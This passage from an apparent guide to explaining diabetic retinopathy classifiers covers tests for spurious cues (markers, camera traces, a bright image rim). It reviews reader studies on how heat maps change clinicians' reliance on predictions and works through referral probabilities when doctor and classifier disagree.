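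Removing a cue is often harder than adding it, because someone has to decide what to put in its place. A mark on the black surround can be painted over in black, but a laser scar has to be replaced with retina, which raises the same problems as filling in any lesion.

### Reversing the link with the label

A paired test measures a cue's effect on the score, but a clinic also needs to know how much the cue could distort the grades. A developer can measure this by testing the classifier on photographs in which the cue and the label have the opposite relationship from the one in training.

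In November 2026, Zhang and colleagues, who built the prototype grader, reported such an experiment. They added an artificial marker to training photographs so that its presence was associated with grade 2 or above. The marker was in a corner outside the retina in one version and at a fixed place on the retina in the other. They tested the classifiers on two datasets left out of training, under three conditions: without markers, with markers linked to grade as in training, and with that link reversed. The table gives the average QWK over three training runs.

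| Classifier | Marker | Dataset | No marker | Usual link | Reversed link |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Outside the retina | APTOS | 0.815 | 0.796 | 0.604 |
| Ordinary | Outside the retina | DDR | 0.680 | 0.802 | 0.644 |
| Ordinary | On the retina | APTOS | 0.835 | 0.818 | 0.639 |
| Ordinary | On the retina | DDR | 0.681 | 0.800 | 0.633 |
| Prototype | Outside the retina | APTOS | 0.851 | 0.851 | 0.851 |
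| Prototype | Outside the retina | DDR | 0.732 | 0.732 | 0.732 |
| Prototype | On the retina | APTOS | 0.855 | 0.835 | 0.573 |
| Prototype | On the retina | DDR | 0.716 | 0.819 | 0.619 |

Reversing the link cut the ordinary classifier's QWK by 0.16 to 0.19. On DDR, most of that difference arose because the usual link inflated the classifier's QWK, from about 0.68 without markers to 0.80 with them. A hospital that tested the classifier only on photographs with the usual link would have seen the higher figure and had no reason to suspect a problem.

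In the paired version of the test, adding the corner marker changed the ordinary classifier's probability of referable DR by 0.23 on average and changed the grade it gave to about a quarter of the photographs. A real mark would probably be less strongly correlated with the label than a planted one, so these figures show what a network can learn but don't measure how common such faults are.

The prototype grader was immune to the marker outside the retina because of its mask, which selects the parts of the photograph that count as retina, and not because of its prototypes. An earlier mask included every area with a red value above 25 on a scale of 0 to 255. A white marker on the black surround passed this threshold, so about 70% of the marker's area counted as retina. With that mask, the same trained graders lost 0.245 on APTOS and 0.333 on DDR, more than the ordinary classifier did. Keeping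 only the largest connected bright area excluded the marker and removed the effect without retraining.

No such mask removes a marker on the retina, and with a marker there, the prototype grader's performance dropped by 0.20 to 0.26. Zhang and colleagues had added a penalty during training to discourage prototypes from always responding at the same coordinates. Without the penalty, the drop on DDR was 0.33 instead of 0.20, though it varied widely between runs. The penalty hardly helped on APTOS.

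How serious the marker's effect looks depends on the measure. Adding the marker on the retina changed the prototype grader's probability of referable DR by 0.18 on APTOS and 0.12 on DDR, less than for the ordinary classifier. But it changed the grade of about half the photographs, compared with about a quarter for the ordinary classifier. Many of these changes did not cross the referral threshold. The change in probability matters more to a clinic that uses only the referral decision, but the changes in grade also matter to a clinic that uses the grade to schedule appointments.

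### Holding out a camera or a clinic

Developers can also leave one camera's images out of training and test the classifier on them. This requires no image editing, and it includes differences between cameras that nobody has thought to simulate.

Tang did this in October 2026 with the Brazilian dataset, training on Canon photographs and testing on photographs from both cameras. A retinal foundation model turned each photograph into a list of numbers, and Tang trained five kinds of simple classifier on those numbers. For each task, the table shows the classifier that did best on the Canon validation photographs.

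| Task | Measure | Canon | Nikon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting DR | AUROC | 0.940 | 0.946 |
| Detecting haemorrhages | AUROC | 0.804 | 0.569 |
| Grading DR | QWK | 0.692 | 0.527 |

The new camera had no effect on detecting DR but a large effect on grading it. This is possible because AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, whereas QWK also depends on where the boundaries between grades fall. The new camera did not worsen grading with every classifier. A support vector machine graded the Nikon photographs better than the Canon ones at all four image sizes, for example with a QWK of 0.716 against 0.662.

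Tang's results cannot separate the effect of the camera from the effect of photograph quality, and the patients may also have differed. Nor is the drop in performance evidence that the classifiers used the camera as a cue, because they, like Yang and colleagues' network, had learned from photographs taken with a single camera.

A developer can test whether the classifier uses the camera as a shortcut only if the training photographs came from at least two cameras and referable DR was more common in photographs from one of them. The test uses new photographs from the same cameras, chosen so that referable DR is equally common with each. A classifier that relies on the camera will give more false alarms on photographs from the camera that had more disease in training, and miss more disease on photographs from the other.

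To try to prevent the problem, Sulman and colleagues added a component that predicted each photograph's source dataset and trained the main network to make this prediction difficult. On EyePACS photographs, which they had left out of training, QWK was 0.543 without this addition, 0.524 with it, and 0.520 with a stronger version. They suggest that the method may have been too weak to remove the traces of the source but strong enough to lose useful detail. A developer who uses such a method still has to run the tests.

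### Comparing the classifier with a camera detector

A cue linked to the camera may be too subtle for anyone to describe or edit. Achara, Triantafillou and colleagues (2025), in *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations*, propose a method for such cases, called OSCAR. Applied to cameras, it would need three networks:

- the DR classifier under test
- a DR classifier trained on data in which disease is equally common with each camera
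- a network trained to identify the camera

A program makes heat maps for all three, divides the image into regions, and ranks the regions by their average brightness across many photographs. If the classifier under test uses traces of the camera, its ranking should resemble the camera detector's ranking more than the balanced classifier can explain. OSCAR measures this with a partial correlation:

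ρ = correlation(e_test, e_camera)

Here e_test and e_camera are the parts of the two rankings that the balanced classifier's ranking doesn't predict. A value near 1 means that the classifier under test differs from the balanced one in the regions that reveal the camera. The method also shows which regions contribute most.

Achara and colleagues tested the measure on faces, chest X-rays and brain scans, with sex as the attribute linked to the label. When the link in training was almost complete, the correlation was between 0.76 and 0.97. As they weakened the link, the correlation fell towards zero for chest X-rays and became negative for faces, so the measure responds to the strength of the shortcut.

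A simple classifier could also predict a person's sex from the internal activations of the balanced networks about as well as from those of the biased ones. Identifying the camera from a DR classifier's activations would therefore not show that the classifier uses the camera to predict disease.

OSCAR has not been tested on fundus photographs. The regions must correspond between images, so a developer would first have to mirror the left-eye photographs and separate photographs centred on the macula from those centred on the optic disc. The method also requires camera records, and it depends on heat maps (usually Grad-CAM), with all their weaknesses. The developer could use a high correlation to decide where to try a paired test next.

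### The border glow

Suppose the border in the invented case still has a large positive value after the checks on the heat map's display. The developer finds that the training photographs came from a screening service and a hospital eye clinic, and that the software used to prepare the hospital's photographs left a bright rim around the retina. Referable DR was far more common at the hospital. The ophthalmologist's clinic uses the same software, so its photographs have the rim too.

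The engineer runs the following tests, with invented results:

| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| Replace the rim in the left-eye photograph with the normal edge of the retina | Score falls from 0.81 to 0.63 |
| Make a similar repair to a ring of healthy retina further in | Score falls from 0.81 to 0.80 |
| Add the rim to 200 photographs of healthy eyes | Average score rises from 0.08 to 0.21 |
| Add a grey rim of the same width to those photographs | Average score rises from 0.08 to 0.09 |
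| Add the rim only to diseased eyes in a mixed test set | AUROC is 0.96 |
| Add the rim only to healthy eyes in the same set | AUROC is 0.84 |

The two control edits make it unlikely that the classifier is simply reacting to altered pixels. The rim raises the scores of healthy eyes, and reversing its link with disease lowers the AUROC by 0.12. The border glow was therefore faithful to the classifier's behavior, and the ophthalmologist was right that the border should not have affected the prediction.

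A mask like the prototype grader's would not solve the problem. The rim touches the retina, so it would be part of the largest connected bright area and be counted as retina. The developer could correct the preparation software but should then retest the classifier, because its scores and threshold all came from photographs prepared the old way.

The tests don't explain the bright patch beside the macula. Without the rim, the score is still 0.63, far above the average for a healthy eye. The classifier may also be relying on the possible microaneurysm, a lesion the ophthalmologist overlooked, or a second cue that nobody has tested.

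## Measuring how explanations change clinicians' decisions

The ophthalmologist in the invented case thought the border glow was absurd, and the developer's tests confirmed that the classifier had a fault there. Heat maps would be a useful safeguard if doctors usually reacted this way and trusted a prediction less when its explanation made no sense. Researchers test whether doctors do this through reader studies, experiments in which clinicians grade the same kind of images with and without AI help.

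### Isolating the effect of the explanation

To separate the effect of an explanation, such as a heat map, from the effect of the prediction, a reader study needs three conditions: doctors see the photograph alone, the photograph with the prediction, or the photograph with both the prediction and the explanation. The difference between the last two conditions is the effect of the explanation. Comparing only the first and last measures the combined effect of the prediction and the explanation.

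Many studies leave out the condition in which clinicians see the prediction without an explanation. In *Native Intelligence Emerges from Large-Scale Clinical Practice* (2025), 33 ophthalmologists diagnosed 154 retinal cases unaided. After each diagnosis, they saw the AI system's output and could change their answer. Any improvement could have come from the prediction, the other information displayed with it, or a second look at the image.

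Another problem is that doctors who grade the same photograph twice may remember it. In *AI workflow external validation and development in eye disease diagnosis* (2025), 24 clinicians assessed eyes for macular degeneration in four rounds, alternating between working with and without AI. The rounds were a month apart so that the clinicians would forget the images. Researchers can also avoid this problem by showing each doctor each photograph only once, in a randomly chosen condition.

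Researchers should also score the photographs that the classifier got right separately from those it got wrong. Suppose a classifier makes the right referral decision for 80 of 100 photographs, and a doctor makes these numbers of correct decisions (invented):

| Photographs | With the prediction | With the prediction and a heat map |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier right (80) | 72 | 77 |
| Classifier wrong (20) | 10 | 5 |
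| All (100) | 82 | 82 |

The heat map made the doctor follow the classifier more often, whether the classifier was right or wrong, and the doctor caught half as many of its errors. This effect is not visible in overall accuracy, which was 82% both with and without the heat map.

In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), written explanations raised the share of correct AI advice that people followed from 69.9% to 74.6%. People overrode 40.0% of the wrong advice without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference that could easily be chance. Their overall score improved, but they did not get better at telling good advice from bad.

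If doctors answer both before and after seeing the advice, researchers can calculate two rates:

relative AI reliance = wrong answers changed to the correct advice / all wrong first answers that met correct advice

relative self-reliance = right answers kept despite wrong advice / all right first answers that met wrong advice

Ideally, relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance would both be 100%. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), 46 physicians answered medical questions with advice from a language model, and both rates were about 64%. Relative AI reliance was 77% when the advice came with a supporting citation and 34% when it didn't, but relative self-reliance was 35% with a citation and 92% without. The cited and uncited answers may have differed in other ways, but the pattern suggests that a citation made the physicians more willing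 to accept advice whether or not it was correct.

Good classifiers make few errors, so a study has to include extra ones on purpose. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 40% to 50% in the share of wrong predictions that doctors override, researchers need about 385 gradings of wrong predictions in each condition, by the usual formula for comparing two proportions. They need more if gradings by the same doctor tend to be alike.

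### Google's study of heat maps for DR

Google researchers compared three conditions for grading DR in *Using a Deep Learning Algorithm and Integrated Gradients Explanation to Assist Grading* (Sayres, Taly and colleagues, 2019). Ten readers (five general ophthalmologists, four retina specialists and one retina fellow) graded 1,796 photographs from 1,612 patients. In the second condition they saw the classifier's score for each of the five grades, and in the third they also saw a heat map made with Integrated Gradients. A panel had adjudicated the reference grades. According to Ophthalmology Times' *Image-reading accuracy Increases with deep-learning DR algorithms* (2019), 70% of the photographs showed no DR.

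The study's accuracy figures for diseased eyes come from an earlier version with nine readers and 1,804 photographs, which Taly, Joseph and colleagues (2019) summarise on Google's research site under almost the same title. These are the shares of eyes with DR that received exactly the right grade:

| Condition | Accuracy on eyes with DR |
|---|---|
| Classifier alone | 57.5% |
| Doctors unaided | 47.5% |
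| Doctors with the classifier's grades | 56.9% |
| Doctors with grades and heat maps | 61.5% |

Most of the improvement came from the grades. The heat maps added 4.6 percentage points, less than the margin of error of about 5.5 points on each of the doctors' figures. For most photographs, Taly and colleagues found that grades with heat maps were no more effective than grades alone. The maps did help when an eye had DR but the classifier was uncertain, when the photograph was of poor quality, and when proliferative disease had signs that doctors often missed, such as laser scars. The benefit for scarred eyes depends on counting treated eyes as proliferative in the reference grades.

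Sayres and colleagues report that grades with heat maps reduced accuracy for patients without DR (P = 0.006). A healthy eye is grade 0, the lowest grade, so any wrong grade for it is too high. Many of these errors were probably grade 1, because the results at the referral threshold changed much less. Sensitivity in this table is the share of photographs with moderate or worse DR that the readers caught.

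| Condition | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Unaided | 79.4% | 96.6% |
| With grades | 87.5% | 96.1% |
| With grades and heat maps | 88.7% | 95.5% |

Suppose a clinic screens 1,000 photographs, 200 of them with moderate or worse DR. By these figures, adding heat maps to the grades would catch two or three more diseased eyes and wrongly refer about five more patients. The confidence intervals overlap for both measures, so neither change is certain.

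Readers also took 10 to 30 seconds longer per image with help, according to a conference talk by Sayres that Nale (2018) reported. Grading time fell in all three conditions during the experiment, most sharply with heat maps. This shows that the readers got faster with practice, but it doesn't show that they stopped overgrading healthy eyes.

The effect of the help depended on the reader's training. General ophthalmologists improved to about the classifier's level, which they could have reached by copying its answers. Retina specialists already performed at about that level and did better than the classifier with either form of help, so they must have combined its output with their own judgement.

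Showing a doctor the classifier's scores for all five grades can be enough to prompt a second look. *Improving the Effectiveness of Diabetic Retinopathy Models* (Sayres and Krause, 2018) describes a photograph with moderate DR that two of three unaided ophthalmologists graded as healthy. The classifier gave some weight to moderate DR but scored another grade higher. All three ophthalmologists who saw the scores without a heat map graded the photograph correctly.

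### Boxes from the sparse BagNet

Djoumessi and colleagues tested the sparse BagNet, which adds up evidence from small patches, with six ophthalmologists who had a median of nine years' experience. Each graded 60 photographs as "DR" or "no DR" in each of three conditions, first alone, then with the prediction and its confidence, and finally with up to twelve boxes around the patches with the most evidence. A third of the photographs showed healthy eyes, a third mild DR and a third moderate DR. The accuracies for moderate DR in the table are calculated from the other rows.

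| Measure | Alone | With prediction | With prediction and boxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, all photographs | 0.611 | 0.758 | 0.786 |
| Accuracy, healthy eyes | 0.567 | 0.842 | 0.817 |
| Accuracy, mild DR | 0.483 | 0.617 | 0.733 |
| Accuracy, moderate DR | 0.78 | 0.82 | 0.81 |
| Time per photograph | 15.2 s | 15.9 s | 11.7 s |

The prediction clearly helped the ophthalmologists, who scored 0.758. However, a reader who accepted every prediction would have scored 0.75, because the researchers had chosen photographs on which the classifier was right exactly 75% of the time.

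The boxes added little overall. They seemed to help most with mild DR, where accuracy rose from 0.617 to 0.733, but that is only 14 more correct gradings out of 120 and could be chance (p = 0.13). Djoumessi and colleagues conclude that explanations help with difficult decisions, but they base this on the comparison with unaided reading (p = 0.0003), which measures the combined effect of the prediction and the boxes.

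The boxes saved about four seconds per photograph compared with either other condition (p < 0.0001). The paper doesn't describe randomizing the order of the three tasks, so practice may have contributed. But the second task was no faster than the first, as it probably would have been if practice alone explained the difference.

The classifier misgraded only 15 of the 60 photographs in each task. Djoumessi and colleagues found no effect on accuracy for these photographs and conclude that the classifier's errors did no harm, but the study could have missed substantial harm. With 90 gradings of these photographs per condition, the margin of error on a difference between two conditions is about 15 percentage points. Readers also spent less time on these photographs when they had boxes than when they had only the prediction (p = 0.003), although they should look longer when the prediction is wrong.

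In each task, the classifier had missed disease in ten of the 15 errors. In only five had it called a healthy eye diseased, which is the error the ophthalmologist in the invented case suspects.

For photographs that the classifier got right, the paper reports p < 0.0001 for the advantage of boxes over the prediction alone. This is hard to reconcile with the overall result, in which boxes produced only about ten more correct gradings out of 360. A p-value that small would require a larger gain on these photographs, offset by a clear loss on the others, but Djoumessi and colleagues found no such loss.

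Three of the six readers had also co-written the paper and marked the lesions used to check the boxes, so they were almost certainly familiar with the boxes beforehand. A replication with outside readers and several hundred gradings of images the classifier got wrong would settle most of these doubts.

### A trial in Mexico

Noriega, Meizner and colleagues (2021) ran a randomised trial at an eye hospital in Mexico City, reported in *Screening Diabetic Retinopathy Using an Automated Retinal Image Analysis System*. Seventeen ophthalmologists training as retina specialists decided whether patients needed a referral. Each graded 15 photographs without help, then 30 with help that alternated at random between the classifier's answer alone and its answer with a bar showing its confidence and a heat map made with layer-wise relevance propagation.

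| Condition | Sensitivity | Specificity | Average of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alone | 87.3% | 86.8% | 87.1% |
| With the answer | 93.3% | 89.3% | 91.3% |
| With the answer, confidence bar and heat map | 91.5% | 79.0% | 85.3% |

When they saw only the classifier's answer, the residents referred about one in ten of the patients who did not need referral. When they also saw the bar and the heat map, they referred about one in five of these patients. The average of their sensitivity and specificity was slightly lower with the full display than with no help.

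Noriega and colleagues did not test the heat map without the confidence bar, so either could have caused the false referrals. Some residents said afterwards that the maps were useful and the bar was confusing, so the bar may have caused the referrals, though people are not always good at identifying what influenced them. The trial also included almost no borderline disease, since only one of the 100 photographs showed mild DR.

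Almost all the patients who did not need a referral had healthy eyes, so the trial suggests the same weakness as Google's study. In the sparse BagNet study, accuracy on healthy eyes was also slightly lower with boxes than with the prediction alone, though the difference was far from significant. One possible reason is that a heat map scaled to its own maximum has a bright spot even when there is nothing to find. A doctor who sees a bright spot on a healthy retina may keep searching there and mistake a speck for a microaneurysm.

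### Heat maps of a deliberately biased model

A heat map that highlights something irrelevant should help doctors most when the model is wrong. *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) tested this with 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants. They diagnosed the causes of patients' acute respiratory failure from a chest X-ray, symptoms, examination findings and laboratory results. The possible causes were pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, and a patient could have more than one.

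The clinicians first diagnosed two patients without AI. They then diagnosed three with predictions from a standard model and three with predictions from a biased model. A random half of the clinicians also saw heat maps with the predictions.

The biases were crude. The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* reports that one model gave a high probability of pneumonia to patients aged 80 or over. The researchers had trained it to predict age and presented its output as a prediction of pneumonia. Its heat maps highlighted signs of age outside the lungs, such as low bone density. Axios' *AI guardrails can fall short in health care* (2023) reports that another model predicted heart failure in overweight patients and that its heat maps highlighted body fat.

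| Model | Explanation | Accuracy compared with 73.0% unaided |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | None | +2.9 points |
| Standard | Heat map | +4.4 points |
| Biased | None | −11.3 points |
| Biased | Heat map | −9.1 points |

The maps recovered 2.3 of the 11.3 points lost to the biased models, with a confidence interval from −2.7 to 7.2. They may have slightly increased the loss or reversed more than half of it, but they did not reliably protect the clinicians.

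These maps were faithful but not plausible, like a map that highlights a camera notch, and the clinicians could check the prediction against symptoms and test results. According to Jabbour, one reason for the failure is that a clinician has to understand both the explanation and what it implies about the model. A highlighted collarbone could mean that the model relies on bone density, but a busy clinician may mistake it for an imprecise map of the lung.

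The study used online cases, and presumably few, if any, of the clinicians specialized in reading X-rays. An ophthalmologist who looks at retinas all day might be more suspicious of a highlighted image border than a hospital physician is of a highlighted collarbone. No comparable experiment has tested this with a biased DR classifier.

### Over-reliance on wrong advice

Experience only partly protects doctors from wrong advice, even in their own specialty. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 40 mammograms with an AI suggestion, which was deliberately wrong for 12 of the mammograms. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists, and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones.

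Doctors who say they are sceptical of AI advice may still follow it. *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* (2025) calls this the perception-behavior gap in its review of earlier experiments. It also cites an experiment in which people often accepted wrong suggestions unless the software made them stop and think first.

An explanation can also persuade clinicians just by being present. To find out whether its content matters, researchers can secretly replace it with a false one. *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes* describes such a control for a system that recommended insulin doses and listed how much each patient characteristic had contributed. In ten cases, the researchers shuffled these contributions at random without telling the clinicians.

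The equivalent for DR would be to show ophthalmologists a heat map from another patient's eye. If they followed the classifier as often with the wrong map as with the right one, the map's content would not have influenced them.

### What clinicians like

Asking clinicians to rate an explanation is easier than measuring their decisions. In *Evaluation of Explainable Deep Learning Methods for Ophthalmic Diagnosis*, Singh, Jothi Balaji and colleagues (2021) asked ten ophthalmologists and four optometrists to rate 13 heat map methods on 60 optical coherence tomography (OCT) scans, which show the layers of the retina in cross-section. The scans showed macular oedema from diabetes, abnormal vessels growing under the retina, or drusen. The raters scored each map from 0 (not relevant) to 5 (fully relevant), and the researchers adjusted the scores for each rater's leniency.

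Deep Taylor, a relative of layer-wise relevance propagation, ranked first, with a median rating of 3.85. Guided Backpropagation came second and SHAP third, while Integrated Gradients, the method used in Google's study, scored 2.5. The raters liked Deep Taylor because it covered more of the diseased area. They found that most methods marked only the boundaries of the disease, and some raters were distracted by the blue speckles representing negative evidence.

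These ratings measure plausibility, because the raters could not tell from a scan and a map whether the classifier had used the highlighted area. Singh and colleagues warn that Guided Backpropagation acts as an edge detector. The boundary of a pocket of fluid is a sharp edge on an OCT scan, so the method could highlight it even if the classifier had not used it.

Making a map more likeable can make it less informative. Singh and colleagues suggest that developers remove the blue speckles in practice, which would make the map easier to read but would also remove what counted against the diagnosis.

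The raters also agreed only moderately, with most correlations between two raters' scores around 0.5. One rater, who had less experience with OCT, gave scores that correlated slightly negatively with those of two others. Even so, 11 of the 14 raters said they would like an explainable system to assist them.

Newer work often relies on the same kind of evidence. In *Clinician-Centered Evaluation Framework for Explainable AI Heatmaps in OCT-Based Retinal Disease Classification*, specialists rated maps of OCT scans for clinical plausibility and preferred TRAST, a method the study introduced. Ophthalmologists rated *DRetNet* (2025), a DR classifier, for interpretability and trustworthiness on a five-point scale. One praised a heat map for finding early signs that people often miss. If the map does find such signs, a reader study could measure how many more cases doctors catch with it.

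Clinicians sometimes dislike the maps they are shown. In *Multimodal Attention-Aware Fusion for Diagnosing Distal Myopathy* (2025), seven radiologists assessed a model for a muscle disease and complained of "very broad and generic" highlighting. Five fully distrusted the model, and the other two leaned towards distrust. Their dislike is no better a test of whether the maps are faithful to the model than the eye specialists' approval.

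Doctors who want explanations can still trust wrong predictions. Wagner and Schlippe (2026) surveyed 33 physicians in *A User-Centric Analysis of Explainability in AI-Based Medical Image Diagnosis*, and 88% agreed that it is important for AI to explain a diagnosis. The physicians gave their highest rating to explanations that combined a box around the abnormality with a written report. Across all the explanation methods, half of the participants trusted false AI diagnoses.

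### Reader studies up to 2026

Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues (2026), in *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, reviewed 51 studies in which clinicians evaluated explanations of medical images. Of the 34 that explicitly measured decisions or accuracy, 23 found an improvement. This count is too favourable to explanations because some studies compared explained AI with no AI, so their improvement may have come entirely from the AI's prediction.

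Studies that isolate the effect of the explanation are less encouraging. In one, 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. They were 82.5% accurate unaided, 87.7% with the model's prediction, and 88.5% with both the prediction and SmoothGrad heat maps. The gain from adding the heat maps was not statistically significant, and 31% of the changes the neurosurgeons made because of the maps were incorrect. In another study, 28 clinicians assessing breast cancer became less accurate as the AI display grew more detailed.

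Only six of the 51 studies explicitly tested whether explanations protect clinicians from wrong predictions. Two found a benefit, two found harm, one found no effect and one had mixed results. Ud Din and colleagues discuss a larger experiment separately because its explanations were made by hand. It collected 2,760 decisions from 92 radiologists and found that heat maps did not reduce over-reliance on wrong suggestions, with or without numerical details. Ud Din and colleagues also discuss an eye-tracking experiment in which physicians did not look longer at explanations when the AI advice was unsafe.

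The two studies that found a benefit had redesigned the advice to make doctors compare alternatives. One presented ten clinicians with evidence both for and against a diagnosis. The other showed 16 clinicians similar past cases, and accuracy rose from 78.8% to 80.9%. A DR system could similarly display the evidence against referral beside the evidence for it. Both studies were small, so larger trials would have to confirm the benefit.

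Most of this research is weak. Ud Din and colleagues rated about 60% of the studies as having a high risk of bias, and the median study had ten clinicians. None measured patient outcomes or followed clinicians over time to see whether they learned when to distrust the AI. In the one study the reviewers describe as a real-time deployment, 45 emergency physicians received predictions and Grad-CAM maps for chest X-rays during routine work. The model was accurate, but the physicians did not change their diagnoses.

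Recruiting clinicians is slow and expensive, so some researchers use substitutes. *Simulating Clinical AI Assistance using Multimodal LLMs* (2025) had language models play the clinician in a DR study because testing every form of AI output on real clinicians is "not scalable". Such simulations can help researchers choose which designs to test on clinicians. They cannot show whether a tired ophthalmologist would notice a bright border on a heat map, because a language model may respond to the heat map differently.

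### A reader study for the border glow

The developer in the invented case could test whether other ophthalmologists would catch the fault. The study would use photographs of healthy eyes that the classifier wrongly refers because of the bright rim, mixed with others that it classifies correctly. Each ophthalmologist would see a third of the photographs with only the prediction, a third with the correct heat map and a third with a heat map from another eye that has no border glow.

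Suppose the ophthalmologists override 50% of the wrong referrals when they see only the prediction. If they override 70% with the correct map and 51% with the other map, they probably caught the additional errors because of the border glow. If they override 70% with either map, seeing any map makes them more careful, whatever it highlights. If the figure stays near 50% with either map, the ophthalmologist who objected to the border was unusually alert, and the clinic should not count on the next one to notice it.

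## Settling a disagreement between doctor and classifier

The left-eye photograph in the invented case scores 0.63 even without the bright rim, so the patient may still need a specialist. The developer may need months to find and fix the classifier's faults, and the clinic needs a way to decide on the referral much sooner.

### Possible causes

| Cause of the disagreement | Observation that points to it |
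|---|---|
| The doctor missed a lesion | A second grader who has not seen the heat map marks a lesion there, and it reappears in a new photograph |
| The grade is borderline | Both graders see the same mark but disagree about what it is, for example a microaneurysm or a haemorrhage |
| Dust on the lens | The mark stays at the same place in the frame when the eye moves |
| Another eye disease | The mark moves with the retina but is not a DR lesion (drusen, for example) |
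| A misleading heat map | Filling the highlighted area with healthy retina hardly changes the score |
| A spurious cue | Removing the cue changes the score much more than a control edit does |

Clinicians can make most of these observations themselves, but testing the map or a spurious cue requires someone who can edit the photograph and rerun the classifier. More than one cause can apply to the same eye. In the invented case, the rim accounts for part of the score, and a missed lesion could account for much of the rest.

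The size of the disagreement can suggest its cause. When Krause and colleagues compared the ophthalmologists' majority vote with the specialists' consensus, the vote was too low for 114 photographs. In 63 of these, the ophthalmologists had missed a microaneurysm, but this never made their grade more than one too low. They were two grades too low on 22 photographs, most often because of a dispute about whether a mark was a haemorrhage (11 photographs). The ophthalmologist in the invented case should therefore look for a small haemorrhage or exudate, since another microaneurysm would not change the referral.

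Doctors also mistake dust for disease. In 33 of the 39 disagreements about artefacts, a doctor voted for too high a grade. A classifier trained on grades like these may learn the same mistake.

### The order of the checks

It makes sense to start with checks that need nothing more from the patient. The ophthalmologist rereads the original photograph at full resolution, rather than the shrunken, colour-adjusted copy that the classifier receives, and writes down a grade before looking at the heat map again.

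The next step is to search the highlighted patch and about one grid cell beyond it, since the map may be computed on a coarse grid. It also helps to search an unhighlighted area of the same size just as carefully. If that area has similar specks, a speck in the patch is weaker evidence.

The clinic then retakes the photograph with the patient looking slightly to one side. A 5-degree turn of the gaze shifts the retina by about a ninth of the width of a 45-degree photograph, or 57 pixels in an image 512 pixels wide. A lesion shifts with the vessels around it, while dust on the lens stays where it was. If the patient has gone home, the ophthalmologist can check the same position in other patients' photographs from that camera. Krause and colleagues found that artefacts from dust or marks on the lens recurred across many images. Movement does not prove that a mark is a DR lesion, since pigment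 spots and drusen move with the retina too.

The clinic can also run the classifier on the new photograph. A much lower score would suggest that something temporary, such as a reflection, had raised the first score. In the invented case, a second high score would only weakly confirm the first, because the same software adds the same rim to every photograph.

If the doubt remains, a second grader reads both photographs without knowing the first reading, the score or the map. If the two graders disagree, they should discuss the photographs instead of collecting more votes. When Krause and colleagues pooled the votes of all six doctors, the majority missed 32 of the 210 photographs with moderate or worse DR, seven more than the majority of the three specialists alone.

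The last step is to examine the eye. Drops widen the pupil so that a specialist can see much more of the retina, and an OCT scan measures retinal thickness, which shows any macular oedema. This is the most reliable check, but a referral would have provided most of it anyway. The clinic therefore first needs a rough estimate, from the earlier checks, of how likely referable DR is.

### The chance of referable DR

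Suppose that 10% of the people screened have referable DR, which is close to the 11.6% of photographs with moderate or worse DR in Krause and colleagues' test set. The classifier has a sensitivity and a specificity of 90%. The doctor, reading the photograph alone, has a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 95%. For 1,000 people, this gives:

| Group | Referable DR | No referable DR | Share with referable DR |
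|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone screened | 100 | 900 | 10% |
| Flagged by the classifier | 90 | 90 | 50% |
| Flagged, but the doctor disagrees | 18 | 85.5 | 17% |

Based on the flag alone, an eye has a 50% chance of referable DR, because the classifier flags 10% of the much larger healthy group and 90% of the diseased group, which comes to 90 eyes from each. The doctor misses 20% of the 90 diseased eyes and correctly clears 95% of the 90 healthy ones.

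The same calculation is shorter in odds, the chance of disease divided by the chance of no disease. Each new finding multiplies the odds by its likelihood ratio, which is how common the finding is in diseased eyes divided by how common it is in the others:

odds = (0.10 / 0.90) × (0.90 / 0.10) × (0.20 / 0.95) = 0.21

Odds of 0.21 correspond to a chance of 0.21 / 1.21, or 17%.

So after the doctor's negative reading, the patient is still more likely to have referable DR than before the screening. A second reading costs so little that sending the patient home without one would be hard to justify. If a second grader with the same error rates also finds nothing, the chance of referable DR falls to about 4%. If the second grader finds referable DR, it rises to 77%.

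Real figures can leave more doubt about a doctor's negative reading. In Krause and colleagues' study, 204 of the classifier's 327 flags were right, and the specialists had sensitivities of 74% to 82%. If one of them read a flagged case as negative, the same arithmetic would give a 23% to 30% chance that the flag was right.

Krause and colleagues suggest that screening by the classifier, followed by manual review of its positive results, would probably be highly sensitive and highly specific. The example supports the claim about specificity, since the review removes 85.5 of the 90 false alarms. But the review also dismisses 18 of the 90 diseased eyes the classifier flagged, which lowers the combined sensitivity from 90% to 72%. If a reviewer can overrule every flag, the combination cannot be more sensitive than the reviewer. Reviewers would need something better than one look at the same photograph,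 such as a second grader or a scan.

### Errors in common

The 17% is based on the assumption that the doctor's errors are independent of the classifier's. If they were, diseased eyes that the classifier caught would be no easier for the doctor to diagnose than those it missed, and healthy eyes that it wrongly flagged would be no harder than other healthy eyes. Both are doubtful, because a large haemorrhage is obvious to both the doctor and the classifier, and both can mistake a speck of dust for a sign of disease.

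The next table keeps the overall error rates the same and changes only how far the errors overlap.

| Overlap | Flagged eyes the doctor clears: diseased | Not diseased | Chance of referable DR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent errors | 18 | 85.5 | 17% |
| The doctor misses every diseased eye the classifier misses | 10 | 85.5 | 10% |
| The classifier also flags every eye the doctor wrongly calls diseased | 18 | 45 | 29% |
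| Both kinds of overlap | 10 | 45 | 18% |

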